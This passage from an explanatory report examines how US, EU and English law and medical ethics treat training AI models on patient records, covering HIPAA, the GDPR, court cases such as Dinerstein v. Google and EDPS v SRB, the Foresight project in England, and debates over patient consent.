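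California and Texas prohibit re-identifying patients, which closes part of the gap that HIPAA leaves once a company has bought de-identified data. California also requires contracts for the sale of such data to ban re-identification. Illinois's patient rights law adds less because it allows disclosures that other state or federal law permits, so a hospital that complies with HIPAA will often comply with the Illinois law too.

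### Is a trained model PHI?

PHI includes health information that someone could reasonably be expected to use to identify a patient, so a file of model weights may contain PHI even without a patient's name on it. When given a patient's appointment details, the family practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested disclosed true diagnoses of HIV and abortion. If a hospital knows that its model does this, it would be hard to argue that the weights contain no PHI.

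HHS came closest to an official answer in January 2025, in the explanatory text of a proposed revision of HIPAA's Security Rule. It stated that HIPAA protects electronic PHI in "AI training data, prediction models, and algorithm data" that a regulated organization keeps for its covered functions, such as providing care. It also noted that generative AI tools had already output names and personal information from their training data, and warned that training on patient data could lead to improper disclosures.

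HHS's wording protects patient information inside a model, but it does not state that every model trained on PHI is PHI, or how to establish whether a particular model contains any. The most natural test is whether someone can extract the information. A hospital would then need to run extraction tests before sharing a model trained on raw notes, and a negative result would help only until someone found a stronger attack. The hospital would have a better case if it had trained the model with strong differential privacy for each patient.

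But HHS added in a footnote that an organization holding PHI for research is not performing a covered function. A model trained under a research waiver therefore seems to fall outside the statement, even if a model trained on the same notes for operations falls within it. HHS did not explain what happens when a hospital starts using its research model in patient care.

If a model is PHI, its hospital can't publish or sell the weights without patients' authorization, and if someone steals a copy, the hospital may have to report the breach to every affected patient. If the model is not PHI, HIPAA imposes none of these requirements.

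The explanatory text shows how HHS reads the current rules, but it carries less weight than a regulation. HHS's list of its HIPAA guidance, as reviewed in April 2026, had no item on AI training. Inside Privacy (2026), a law firm's blog, highlighted the health privacy rules that HHS planned for the rest of the year, and none concerned AI training.

### The proposed Security Rule

The January 2025 proposal to amend the Security Rule would change how hospitals must protect electronic PHI. It would not require them to ask patients about model training, because the Privacy Rule governs what PHI may be used for. Hospitals would have to keep a written inventory of their technology, which HHS expects to include AI software trained on PHI. Their risk assessments would have to consider how much PHI an AI tool can access and who sees its output. The proposal would also require encryption, multi-factor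 authentication and yearly penetration tests.

HHS received nearly 5,000 comments on its proposed changes to the HIPAA Security Rule, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027*. It had planned to issue a final rule in May 2026, but *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (Higgins and Hafkey, 2026) reports that the government has since reclassified the proposal as a "long-term action" and moved the projected date to July 2027. That date is an estimate, and the final text could differ from the proposal. HHS says the existing Security Rule stays in force in the meantime. That rule requires hospitals to assess risks to electronic PHI, including when they use it with AI.

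### Dinerstein v. Google

In 2017, Google announced a project with the University of Chicago to predict patients' readmissions and other medical events. The university had agreed to give Google the records of every adult it treated between January 2010 and June 2016. The published study described the records as de-identified, but the contract classified them as a limited data set. The records included dates of service and free-text notes, unlike those the University of California, San Francisco, contributed to the same study.

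Matt Dinerstein, a patient at the Chicago hospital in June 2015, sued on behalf of everyone whose records Google received. He alleged that the university had not properly removed identifying details from the notes, and that Google could identify patients by matching the dates to location data from their phones. He did not allege that Google had identified anyone, and the contract prohibited it. He also argued that the license Google gave the university to use the trained models was payment for the records, which would make the transfer a sale without authorization.

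HIPAA doesn't let patients sue over violations, so Dinerstein relied mainly on the hospital's forms. In one, he had agreed that researchers could use his information in studies that the IRB approved as minimal risk, and that he would not share in any profits. In the same form, the hospital promised to comply with federal and state law and to make "all efforts" to protect his privacy. In a separate notice, it promised to get written permission before selling his information.

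In *Dinerstein v. Google* (September 2020), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held that a patient can sue over a broken promise to follow HIPAA, even though HIPAA itself gives no right to sue. But it found the hospital's "all efforts" promise too vague to enforce and dismissed the whole case. One obstacle was that Dinerstein had not shown that his information had lost any value, and the court counted only the patient's loss, not the hospital's or Google's gain.

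In July 2023, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason. It ruled that Dinerstein lacked standing, meaning he had not described an injury real enough for a federal court to hear his case. midpage's summary, *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC* (2023), sets out the court's answers to his arguments:

- The transfer of records without direct identifiers had not harmed his privacy in a concrete way.
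- A broken contract is not enough by itself, without some harm that follows from it.
- He had not lost money, and a benefit to the university was not a loss to him.
- The risk that Google would identify him later was too speculative to justify an order against it.

The appeals court therefore did not decide whether the transfer complied with HIPAA or whether a license to a model counts as payment, and both questions remain open for other hospitals that trade records for access to a model. The ruling also makes it difficult for patients to sue in federal court over training on scrubbed notes, because the danger is usually something that someone might do later with the notes or the model. In July 2026, a federal court in California took a similar approach in *Thele v. Google*, a case about Google's Gemini features that did not involve medical records. Inside Class Actions explains that the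 plaintiffs had described what the tool could do with their data but not what it had done.

A patient who could show that a model had disclosed their diagnosis to someone would have a much stronger case. HHS and state attorneys general can enforce HIPAA without proving that any patient suffered this kind of injury, and state courts don't have to apply the federal test for standing.

### Recordings at Dayton Children's Hospital

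*Children’s hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, November 2026) describes a newer case about Abridge, software that records a visit and drafts the clinician's note. A parent of two patients at Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio has sued the hospital, also on behalf of other families, over its use of the software. The suit alleges that recordings went to Abridge's servers, where the company used them to improve its products, and that the hospital did not properly obtain parents' consent for this. The parent also claims not to have known that the software was running.

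The hospital strongly disputes these allegations and says the technology it uses is secure and HIPAA-compliant. The complaint's claim that the hospital had adopted Abridge in all its clinics by May 2025 looks doubtful, because a local television station reported around that time that a quarter of the hospital's clinicians were using such software.

If the case reaches the HIPAA questions, much may depend on the hospital's contract with Abridge, especially whether it let the company de-identify the recordings for its own use. Audio is harder to de-identify than text. Safe Harbor's list of identifiers includes voice prints, so a company relying on it would probably have to discard the audio and remove identifiers from the transcript. A parent's objection to being recorded without notice could succeed or fail under other laws, regardless of the contract.

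### Records entered into outside AI tools

In a notice published on November 5, Weill Cornell Medicine in New York said it had found that people it did not name had entered patients' information into AI tools for research without the patients' permission, violating its privacy policies (Stempniak, *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says*, 2026). The information included medical record numbers, dates of service, diagnoses and treatment plans, but not names, addresses or Social Security numbers.

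These records were not de-identified, even without names, because they included record numbers and exact dates, which are both on the Safe Harbor list of identifiers. A limited data set may not include record numbers either. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and gave staff more training. It reported that its own investigation found no evidence that unauthorized people had seen or misused the information.

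Loma Linda University Health (2026), in California, reported a similar incident in a study that an IRB had approved. On May 25, someone working on the study accidentally uploaded a file to an outside AI platform. The file may have included a record number, a date of birth and some details of orthopedic care. The hospital asked the platform to delete it.

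## The law in the European Union and England

The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), covers nearly everyone who handles personal data, meaning information about an identifiable living person. HIPAA regulates certain kinds of organizations, and a hospital can take its notes outside that law by removing a fixed list of details. The GDPR has no such list. A technology company that buys hospital notes must follow the GDPR for as long as the notes relate to identifiable patients. The United Kingdom kept a very similar version, the UK GDPR, when it left the EU.

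### A lawful basis and an exception

The GDPR uses the term controller for whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A controller that wants to train a model on patient records has to satisfy two separate rules. Article 6 requires one of six lawful bases, as it does for any personal data. Article 9 then prohibits the use of health data unless one of ten exceptions also applies. For model training, the likely pairs are:

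| Situation | Article 6 basis | Article 9 exception | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer asks each patient | Consent | Explicit consent | Reaching millions of people, who can later withdraw |
| A public hospital or university does research | A task in the public interest | Scientific research | Needs a supporting EU or national law |
| A company does research | Legitimate interests that the patients' interests don't outweigh | Scientific research | Needs the same law, and must pass the balancing test |
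| A hospital improves its own services | A task in the public interest | Managing health care | Hard to stretch to a general-purpose model |

Under the GDPR, consent must be specific, informed and freely given. Researchers can't always describe their purposes fully in advance, so a patient may consent to an area of research. The patient may withdraw consent at any time. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, but the controller must stop using the patient's data and might have to retrain the model if it has memorized the record.

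A research team may ask for patients' consent to take part because an ethics committee requires it, but still rely on the public interest as its legal basis for processing their data under the GDPR. A patient who is told only "we have your consent" can't tell which law the team means.

The research exception applies only under an EU or national law that is proportionate to its aim and protects patients, so the rules vary by country. Germany's Health Data Use Act of 2024 lets hospitals reuse the records they already hold for research and quality assurance without consent, but it generally bars them from passing the records on. In France, researchers who follow a standard procedure from the data protection authority can reuse existing records after informing patients and giving them a chance to object.

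The GDPR also loosens other rules for research. It treats research as compatible with the purpose for which a hospital first collected the data. Researchers who got records from someone else don't have to notify every patient if that would take disproportionate effort, and researchers may refuse to erase a record if erasure would seriously impair the study. In return, they must use no more data than they need, and only data that don't identify patients when such data would serve the purpose. As with HIPAA waivers, that last duty poses a problem for a developer who trains on raw notes.

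### When notes stop being personal data

Anonymous data fall outside the GDPR. Data are anonymous if no one could identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used", given the cost, the time and the available technology. Data are pseudonymised if someone with extra information can link them back to a person. For example, if a hospital replaces Anna Brandt's name with a code and keeps the table that links codes to names, her note is pseudonymised.

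Lawyers long disagreed about whether such a note is also personal data for a recipient who never sees the table. The EU Court of Justice addressed this question in *EDPS v SRB* on 4 September 2025. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that handles failing banks, had asked the shareholders and creditors of a Spanish bank for comments. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, which had no access to the key. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them it would share comments with Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, sided with them, and the SRB challenged that decision in court.

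The Court decided that pseudonymised data remain personal data for the organization that holds the key, but might not be personal data for a recipient who can't identify anyone, either by getting the key or by comparing the data with other sources. However, the organization that collects the data must tell people at the time of collection who will receive their data. The SRB therefore had to name Deloitte even if the comments were anonymous in Deloitte's hands.

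A hospital that sends coded notes to a model developer is in the same position as the SRB. The notes remain personal data for the hospital, which needs a lawful basis and an Article 9 exception to share them and generally has to tell patients who receives them. The developer may be able to argue that the GDPR doesn't apply to its copy. That argument is harder for clinical notes than for comments on a bank, because the notes contain ages, jobs, rare diseases and dates that a developer could look up elsewhere.

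English courts no longer have to follow new EU rulings, but the Court of Appeal has reasoned similarly in a case about a cyberattack on the retailer DSG. *Data Matters* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Bevan Brittan, describes the case. The attackers could not identify the people in the data they took, so a lower tribunal had concluded that the data were not personal. The Court of Appeal disagreed because DSG could identify those people, and it was concerned that otherwise companies would have no duty to protect such data against ransomware.

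### When a trained model is anonymous

Regulators have also disagreed about whether trained models contain personal data. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that language models store none, because training turns text into word fragments and the statistical relations between them. On that view, a hospital could share a model's weights without complying with the GDPR, even if it had trained the model unlawfully.

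The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024 after a request from Ireland. In its view, a model trained on personal data may or may not be anonymous, and authorities must decide case by case. To count as anonymous, a model must meet two conditions:

- The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about the people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant.
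- The likelihood that someone could obtain such data by querying the model, on purpose or by accident, is also insignificant.

As with notes, both conditions cover all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. Authorities should consider what extra information an attacker could get, what getting it would cost, and how technology may develop. They should also consider unintended users, such as someone with a leaked copy. A model that anyone can download therefore has to be more resistant to attack than a model that runs inside a hospital.

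The developer has to show that the model passes. The Board lists several kinds of evidence for an authority to examine:

1. How the developer chose the data, and whether it removed or masked identifiers and irrelevant records before training.
2. Whether it trained in a way that limits memorization, for example by preventing overfitting or using differential privacy.
3. What measures restrict the model's outputs.
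4. How the model performed in tests of membership inference, of reproducing training text and of reconstructing records.
5. What the developer wrote down, including its risk assessments, its assumptions about attackers and the advice of its data protection officer.

If an authority can't confirm from this material that the model is anonymous, it may conclude that the developer has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record. The Board gives no number for "insignificant", just as HHS gives none for "very small". The Opinion doesn't cover the special rules for health data. It discusses when legitimate interests can justify training, but a developer using patient records would still need an Article 9 exception.

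### If the training was unlawful

The Board distinguishes three situations in which a developer trained on personal data without a proper legal basis.

If the model still contains personal data and its developer goes on to use it, the authority must decide whether training and use have separate purposes, and how far the original breach affects the lawfulness of the later use. If another organization uses such a model, it must have made a reasonable check that the developer did not build it unlawfully. It should look at where the data came from and whether a court or authority has found a breach, and check more thoroughly when the risks are higher. If the developer has made the model truly anonymous before anyone uses it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation, and the earlier breach does not affect the lawfulness of that operation. The GDPR still applies to any patient data that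 users later enter into the model.

In all three situations, an authority can penalize the training itself. It can impose a fine, suspend the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawfully used records. If that isn't possible, it can order the erasure of the whole training set or the model, as long as the order is proportionate.

The third situation benefits developers who can demonstrate anonymity, and it could be criticized for letting them train unlawfully, accept the fine and keep a valuable model. But demonstrating anonymity is so difficult for clinical models that few developers could count on it.

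### A clinical model that leaks

Suppose a European chain of clinics had trained the family practice model that Ronaghi and colleagues tested. The model leaked information only when the attacker had a patient's appointment details, since attacks using only public facts did no better than chance.

Whether the model is anonymous would then depend on who could be expected to have the appointment details. If the chain published the weights, it seems clear that the model would not be anonymous. Relatives, employers and billing clerks have such details, and anyone could run the model, so the chance of extraction would not be insignificant. The weights would contain health data, and publishing them would disclose that data to the world without any obvious Article 9 exception.

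If the chain limited the model to doctors who may already open the same charts, a leak to one of them would reveal little new. The weights would probably still be personal data, because the Board's test also considers what staff and thieves could extract, but the chain could rely on the same legal grounds as for the charts. It would have to secure the model as it does the charts and respond to patients' requests to see or erase their data.

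A second hospital that bought the model could not simply trust the seller and should ask which records went into training, what the legal basis was and which attacks the seller had tried. A near-chance score on a simple membership test should not satisfy the hospital, because such tests badly understated how much clinical BERT models had retained. If an authority found the training unlawful, the seller could try to make the model anonymous through unlearning, but current methods either leave much of the data in place or damage the model, so retraining or deletion would be more realistic.

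### The European Health Data Space

Under the GDPR, a developer who wants records from several countries has to comply with each country's research law and persuade each hospital to cooperate. Regulation 2025/327, which creates the European Health Data Space, is meant to replace much of this with a single procedure. Hospitals and other large holders of health data will have to make records, including electronic health records, available for purposes other than the patient's own care (secondary use). This duty doesn't depend on the patient's consent. Very small businesses, which would include many family practices, are exempt by default.

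A developer applies to a national health data access body for a permit. The permitted purposes include scientific research related to health or care, which expressly covers training, testing and evaluating algorithms, including those in AI systems and medical devices. Both companies and universities can apply. The regulation prohibits using the data to make decisions that harm a person, set insurance terms, make job offers or advertise.

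The access body supplies anonymous data unless the applicant shows that it needs pseudonymised data, as most developers of foundation models presumably would. The developer then works inside a secure processing environment, may not try to identify patients, and may take out only non-personal data. On that wording, a trained model can leave the environment only if it is anonymous, so the Board's December 2024 test could determine whether the developer can use it elsewhere.

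Patients can opt out of secondary use at any time without giving a reason, and can change their minds later. The opt-out applies only to permits issued after it. If Anna Brandt lived in the EU and opted out in May, a developer who got a permit in April could keep training on her record until the permit expired, which can take up to ten years. Countries may also let public bodies use opted-out records for certain important public purposes when those bodies can't get the data another way.

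The European Health Data Space regulation entered into force on 26 March 2025, but its rules on secondary use mostly apply from 26 March 2029. The rules for some kinds of data, such as genomic and clinical trial data, apply from March 2031. Until then, developers depend on national laws. The regulation does not apply in England.

### The proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for an organization that has no reasonable means of identifying the person, even if another organization does. The amendments would also confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train AI, and would add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite a developer's efforts to keep them out.

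The exception would do little for medical models trained on patient records, because health data are the main content of those records rather than incidental to them. The new definition matters more. It resembles the ruling in *EDPS v SRB*, but critics fear it would let companies declare coded data anonymous too easily. In February 2026, the Board and the EDPS jointly urged legislators not to adopt the definition.

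The proposal has no legal effect unless the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, agree on a text. Until then, the existing definition and the Court's interpretation of it apply.

### The duty of confidence in England

In England, a hospital must satisfy both the UK GDPR and a much older rule made by judges. Someone who receives information in confidence, as a doctor does, may not disclose it without a legal justification. Patients implicitly agree to their care team sharing it for their treatment. For other purposes, the hospital needs the patient's consent, a legal power or duty to disclose, or an overriding public interest. The duty continues after the patient's death, when the UK GDPR no longer applies.

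A basis under Articles 6 and 9 therefore doesn't by itself allow a hospital to send identifiable notes to outside researchers. Regulations under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 let the Health Research Authority lift the duty of confidence for a particular research project, so that notes can be used without patients' consent. An independent committee, the Confidentiality Advisory Group, advises the authority on each application. For purposes other than research, the health secretary decides.

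The project must have a medical purpose, serve patient care or the public interest, and have no practicable alternative, given the cost and the available technology. The group therefore asks why the researchers can't seek consent or use notes without identifiers. It also expects the researchers to tell patients about the project, let patients object, and reduce their use of identifiable data over time. It reviews the approval every year. A section 251 approval lifts only the duty of confidence, so the project must still comply with the UK GDPR.

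Parliament has also changed the UK GDPR, through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Key provisions took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Bevan Brittan. The Act defines scientific research to include commercial as well as publicly funded work, which makes it easier for a company to rely on the research rules when it trains a model.

### The national data opt-out

Patients in England can register a national data opt-out, which asks the NHS not to use their confidential information for research and planning. Projects with section 251 approval normally have to respect it. It does not apply when:

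- the information is for the patient's own care
- the patient has agreed to that particular project
- a law requires the disclosure, or there is an overriding public interest in it
- the purpose is to control an infectious disease or a similar risk to public health
- the data don't identify the patient

Anna Brandt's opt-out would thus keep her identifiable note out of a university project approved under section 251, but not a scrubbed copy that the hospital considered anonymous. The exception for anonymous data matters most for model training, and it depends on the hospital or NHS England, the body that runs the health service, being right about what counts as anonymous.

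Patients can make a separate choice, often called a Type 1 opt-out, by giving their general practitioner (GP) a form that stops the practice from passing on their identifiable records for purposes other than care. For many patients, GP records are the most sensitive because they cover decades and every kind of problem. Ali (2026), in *Data sovereignty and stewardship*, explains that each GP practice is the controller of its own records and is responsible for how it shares them. *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* describes a 2021 plan to collect pseudonymised GP records for research and planning, which treated everyone who did not opt out as having agreed. The government paused the plan after more than a million people quickly opted out.

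### Foresight

The largest test of these rules so far is Foresight, a model that researchers at University College London and King's College London trained on the coded records of most people in England. Like Curiosity, it learns to predict the next event in a patient's history. Its first version used records from two London hospital trusts. Ball (2025) reports in *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* that the national version used Meta's Llama 2.

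NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* describes training data from about 57 million people, with more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types from November 2018 to December 2023. The data included hospital admissions, diagnoses, procedures, drugs and vaccinations, but no clinicians' notes, which the team hoped to add later along with test results and scans. Amazon and Databricks supplied the computing power but had no access to the data or the model. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's secure data environment, where approved researchers work under NHS control.

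The team announced the project on 7 May 2025. King's College London's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* (2025) quotes the science secretary, Peter Kyle, on the NHS's "secure and anonymised data". The researchers wanted to predict hospital stays, heart attacks and new diagnoses so that the NHS could intervene early. Further down, the announcement explained that the NHS had made the data available for Covid-19 research, that the model was restricted to Covid-related work, and that the team was exploring how to widen its use.

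The GP records were part of a collection that NHS Digital, now part of NHS England, set up in 2020 for pandemic planning and research. The collection includes the coded GP history of every patient in England who has not opted out through their practice, according to medConfidential's *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), a complaint to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator. medConfidential campaigns for the confidentiality of NHS records and is a fierce critic of the project.

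### The objection and the pause

The British Medical Association and Royal College of General Practitioners' joint committee on GP computer systems said it had not known that GP data collected for Covid research were being used to train Foresight. *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (Digital Health News, 2025) reports that the committee asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. David Wrigley of the British Medical Association said it was unclear whether NHS England had followed the correct process. The college's chair, Kamila Hawthorne, told Pulse that GPs wanted to be sure nobody was using the data beyond the intended scope (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*).

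By 4 June 2025, NHS England had paused the project while its data protection officer reviewed it. NHS England told Digital Health News that only approved researchers had worked on the data, that outsiders could not access the data, and that NHS staff check all results before they leave the environment. It also said that the project ran under an agreement with a consortium of researchers, and that the GP Profession Advisory Group, which advises on the use of GP data, had reviewed the agreement.

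In their announcement, the researchers had cited a "rigorous" approval process at the British Heart Foundation Data Science Centre, part of the research institute Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), in which members of the public took part.

These replies don't quite answer the GPs. medConfidential found that the advisory group had considered the consortium's agreement in June 2020 and July 2021, before Foresight began in 2023, and could find no minutes in which the group discussed Foresight. NHS England and the GPs could therefore both be right, since the group could have reviewed the agreement without anyone telling the GPs about the model. The agreement had come to cover more than 100 projects, which HDR UK's center approved itself.

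NHS England ended that route in June 2025 and sent the center's pending projects to its own independent advisers, the Advisory Group for Data. According to medConfidential, the group did not support most of them at first. This suggests that the center's reviews had been less strict than NHS England's, though it doesn't show how the group would have judged Foresight.

### Was it Covid research?

The answer affects almost every legal question in the dispute, including whether the data could be used at all and whether NHS England could set aside the national opt-out. The project's register entry, HDR UK's *Foresight*, describes it as a model of patient trajectories "across the COVID-19 pandemic". According to the entry, earlier models each predicted a single outcome, such as death in hospital with Covid, and the pandemic had shown the need to identify vulnerable people. A defender of the project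 could add that the pandemic delayed care for many other conditions, so predicting heart attacks can be part of studying its effects.

A foundation model learns from everything in the records and can then predict almost anything in them, so restricting what the researchers evaluate doesn't restrict what the model has learned. The team also hoped to widen the model's use. medConfidential accuses the researchers of stretching an emergency exception to cover ordinary research. Its later claim that the Covid limit was added only after the scandal goes too far, because King's College London included the limit in its announcement four weeks before the pause. But someone who read only the headline and the ministers' quotes would hardly have noticed it.

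### Were the data anonymous?

The data Kyle called "anonymised" did not meet the GDPR's standard for anonymity, because NHS England had replaced names, addresses, birth dates and NHS numbers with pseudonyms and could still link the records. medConfidential gives the example of a woman who has had three or more children. Her record still shows the dates of her maternity events, which are almost certainly unique to her, and anyone who recognized them could read the rest of her history.

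In a secure environment, an approved researcher would have to break the rules to look for a particular patient, so the risk of identification is low. That isn't a reason to call the data anonymous, which matters because the national opt-out doesn't apply to anonymous data. For Foresight, NHS England also had the pandemic exception to the opt-out. medConfidential accepts that setting the opt-out aside was legitimate for pandemic purposes, but objects that Foresight may not have had such a purpose.

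The GP data excluded patients who had filed the GP form, but ZME Science reports that their hospital visits and vaccinations could still be included. It also describes removing one person's record from the trained model as impossible. Retraining without the record would work, but doing so for each person would be too expensive at that scale.

The model itself raises the same question as the family practice model did. medConfidential complains that the team had not assessed how it would prove that the weights contain no personal data. The European Data Protection Board's Opinion doesn't bind the ICO, but under its test the lack of such an assessment would count against the developer. The team did not yet need one because the model never left the environment.

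### Where Foresight stands

Critics are the only source for much of what happened after the pause. The ICO's disclosure log, *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), shows that the ICO released only part of its correspondence with NHS England about Foresight when someone requested it. According to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO found that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not, and accepted NHS England's view that Foresight was a Covid project. It also says that NHS England had relied on HDR UK's assurances. If so, the ICO decided who was responsible without independently checking the purpose on which the project's lawfulness depends.

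medConfidential also reports that a new government Direction in 2026 authorized wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. Future projects may therefore no longer have to argue that they are about Covid. The Direction doesn't settle whether Foresight's training complied with the rules in force at the time.

In a preprint published in August 2026, the researchers reported that before the pause they had trained several versions of the model, now called Foresight-E, including one on the full training set. They had also used it to predict direct and indirect Covid outcomes for patients held out for testing, and had calculated overall measures of accuracy. But they had not asked NHS England to check and release those measures, so the preprint gives no performance results. Nobody outside the environment can yet assess how accurate the model's predictions are or how much it has memorized.

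medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) asks what evidence the team had for its optimistic announcement in 2025. The announcement itself was mostly careful to say what the model "could" do, but NHS England went further and wrote that Foresight "demonstrates significant potential benefits". With no released results, that statement has no public support.

The preprint also gives a contact address at HDR UK's center for people who want access to the data. medConfidential takes this as proof that HDR UK acted as a controller after all. The address alone is weak evidence. The center's practice of approving projects is much stronger evidence, because deciding which uses go ahead looks like deciding why and how the data is used.

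NHS England's page on Foresight describes the project as "currently paused", and medConfidential reported after the preprint appeared that it was still paused. The team has not submitted the project to the Advisory Group for Data, according to medConfidential, and the model remains in the secure environment.

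## Whether patients should be asked

The law in the United States, the EU and England often lets developers train models on patient records without asking the patients. Ethicists disagree about whether it should. They differ over what patients owe each other and over practical questions, such as who would refuse and how much their refusals would damage the data.

### Forms of permission

| Form | What the patient learns | What the patient can refuse | What withdrawal does to the record |
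|---|---|---|---|
| Specific consent | The purpose, risks and users of one project | That project | Ends its use in that project |
| Broad consent | A field of research, but not each project | The whole field | Keeps it out of later projects |
| Dynamic consent | New uses as they arise, through a website or app | Particular uses, at any time | Ends the uses the patient switches off |
| Opt-out | That researchers will use the record unless the patient objects | Usually a whole category, such as research | Stops new data from reaching researchers |
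| Waiver | Often nothing | Nothing | Withdrawal isn't possible |
| Notice without choice | That the hospital or company may reuse records | Nothing, except by going elsewhere for care | Withdrawal isn't possible |

Specific consent is poorly suited to foundation models because developers train them before anyone knows all their uses. Maris, Klopotowska and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethics of Leveraging Routinely Collected Patient Data for AI Development*, reviewed 25 publications and held two workshops with Dutch patients, clinicians and AI developers. They stress that researchers should clearly define why they are reusing records. A hospital that trains a general model can't describe its purpose in much detail, so it would have to ask for broad consent.

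In *Reclaiming informed consent to train mental health AI with patient data*, Larrauri, Martinez-Martin and Torous (2026) favor dynamic consent, which lets patients change their choices and hear what researchers did with the data. They also describe meta consent, in which patients choose how researchers ask for their consent. For example, someone might give universities broad consent but want a separate request from every company.

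Consent forms with more choices take patients more effort. *Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026), a small pilot, compared a single-step consent screen with a multi-step one. One participant called the longer version "more detailed, but more confusing." Some participants wanted AI to be a separate category, though one pointed out that patients probably don't know where AI is used.

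None of these forms changes a model that a developer has already trained. An English opt-out stays on the patient's record even after death, according to NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out*. CPRD, a research database of GP records, receives no new data on patients who opt out, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Medical Records*. But a model trained the month before they opted out would keep whatever it had learned from them. Unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model, is unreliable, so in practice a patient's choice can affect only models trained after it is made.

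Many apps rely on something weaker than any of these, a click on "I agree" under terms that few people read. Larrauri and colleagues point out that people who get therapy through an employer's platform may have to accept the terms or go without care.

### The case for not asking

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, base their argument on the duty of easy rescue. In the philosopher Peter Singer's example, a passer-by must save a child drowning in a shallow pond, even if it means getting muddy trousers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues argue that letting researchers use one's records is similar, because it places little burden on the patient and could greatly benefit others. They propose that ethics committees allow minimally risky uses without consent by default, and that a national authority decide on riskier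 ones.

Their estimate of the privacy risk comes from US reports of breaches affecting at least 500 people, which imply a 0.02% chance each year that a breach at a health care provider exposes a given person's record. That adds up to about 1% over 50 years, and many of those breaches had nothing to do with research. The estimate doesn't cover what someone could extract from a trained model, which researchers had hardly begun to test in 2016.

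Asking everyone can also be impracticable. Phoning the 11.7 million patients behind Lang1, at one minute each, would take one person about 100 years of full-time work, and many have died or moved. Asking becomes more practicable as hospitals get easier ways to reach people. In a 2026 UK survey, 74% of adults reported having the NHS app or its equivalent, so the health service could ask most of them at once.

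Researchers also call consent impracticable when asking for it would bias their results. *When is it impractical to ask informed consent?*, a systematic review, distinguishes this problem from being unable to ask. If the patients who agree differ from those who don't, researchers can still carry out the study, but its results may not be valid. That risk is a separate reason to consider a waiver.

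### Replies from the other side

Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, answers Porsdam Mann and colleagues point by point. Ploug objects that a duty to do anything that greatly benefits someone at little sacrifice is not a duty of rescue, because it would oblige a passer-by to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing. A duty to rescue requires preventing harm, and research on records may find nothing new or lead to a drug that few can afford. Giving blood or donating to famine relief prevents harm more reliably. Ploug concludes that patients have a general duty to help others but may choose how.

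States already make people help strangers through taxes, which seems to weaken the case for asking patients. Ploug replies that money reveals nothing about the taxpayer and is not tied to any particular purpose, whereas a health record is personal and contributes directly to a particular study. He concludes that patients should decide what their records are used for. This reply is less convincing for a model trained on millions of records, where one patient's contribution to any result is tiny.

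Ploug also describes harms other than privacy breaches. In several studies, 12% to 15% of patients had withheld information from health care staff because of privacy concerns, which can lead to worse treatment. Research can also stigmatize people without identifying anyone. Ploug's example is a finding that people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost the health system about €1,400 more per year than average.

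Consent does little about that kind of harm. A patient with obesity who refuses to take part is still affected by a study of other people's records. Ploug responds that patients who can refuse can also press researchers to redesign or abandon a project. That might work for a study with a stated aim, but patients have no aim to object to when a developer hasn't decided what a model is for.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Ploug requires only that patients have a choice, adequate information and no undue pressure, and accepts that a form of consent that burdens researchers less may be enough. An opt-out that every patient knew about would nearly meet these conditions. England's falls short, since 36% of adults in the same 2026 survey didn't know they could opt out and another 21% were unsure.

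### Notes written for care

Ali, the London GP trainee, writes that people trust GPs with "their most intimate stories", which doctors write down to care for them. Anna Brandt mentioned her drinking to get treatment, and probably did not imagine that a company would train a product on the note. In the United States, a hospital could remove her identifying details and sell the note to that company without telling her.

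Larrauri and colleagues make this argument for therapy. Therapists who want to record a session for training ask for separate consent, which the patient can withdraw, while digital therapy companies can record every session. They cite reporting that one such company, Lyra Health, used de-identified transcripts to develop a chatbot that it planned to sell to employers and health systems. They want regulators, insurers and health systems to require a separate opt-in for AI training that plainly explains the data, the purpose and the commercial arrangements.

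They limit this proposal to mental health and treat therapy transcripts as different from records of routine care. Mental health information is hard to separate out in a hospital corpus, where a discharge note may mention a suicide attempt next to a blood pressure reading. They also want patient organizations on the boards that govern these models, because a company can draw conclusions about a whole group from data that identify none of its members.

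*LLM research on public biosignals data is needed to protect patients* goes further and calls for opt-in consent that explicitly covers language models. Under its proposal, researchers would tell participants what a model could infer from their data, that training is practically irreversible, and that nobody knows what future models will be able to do.

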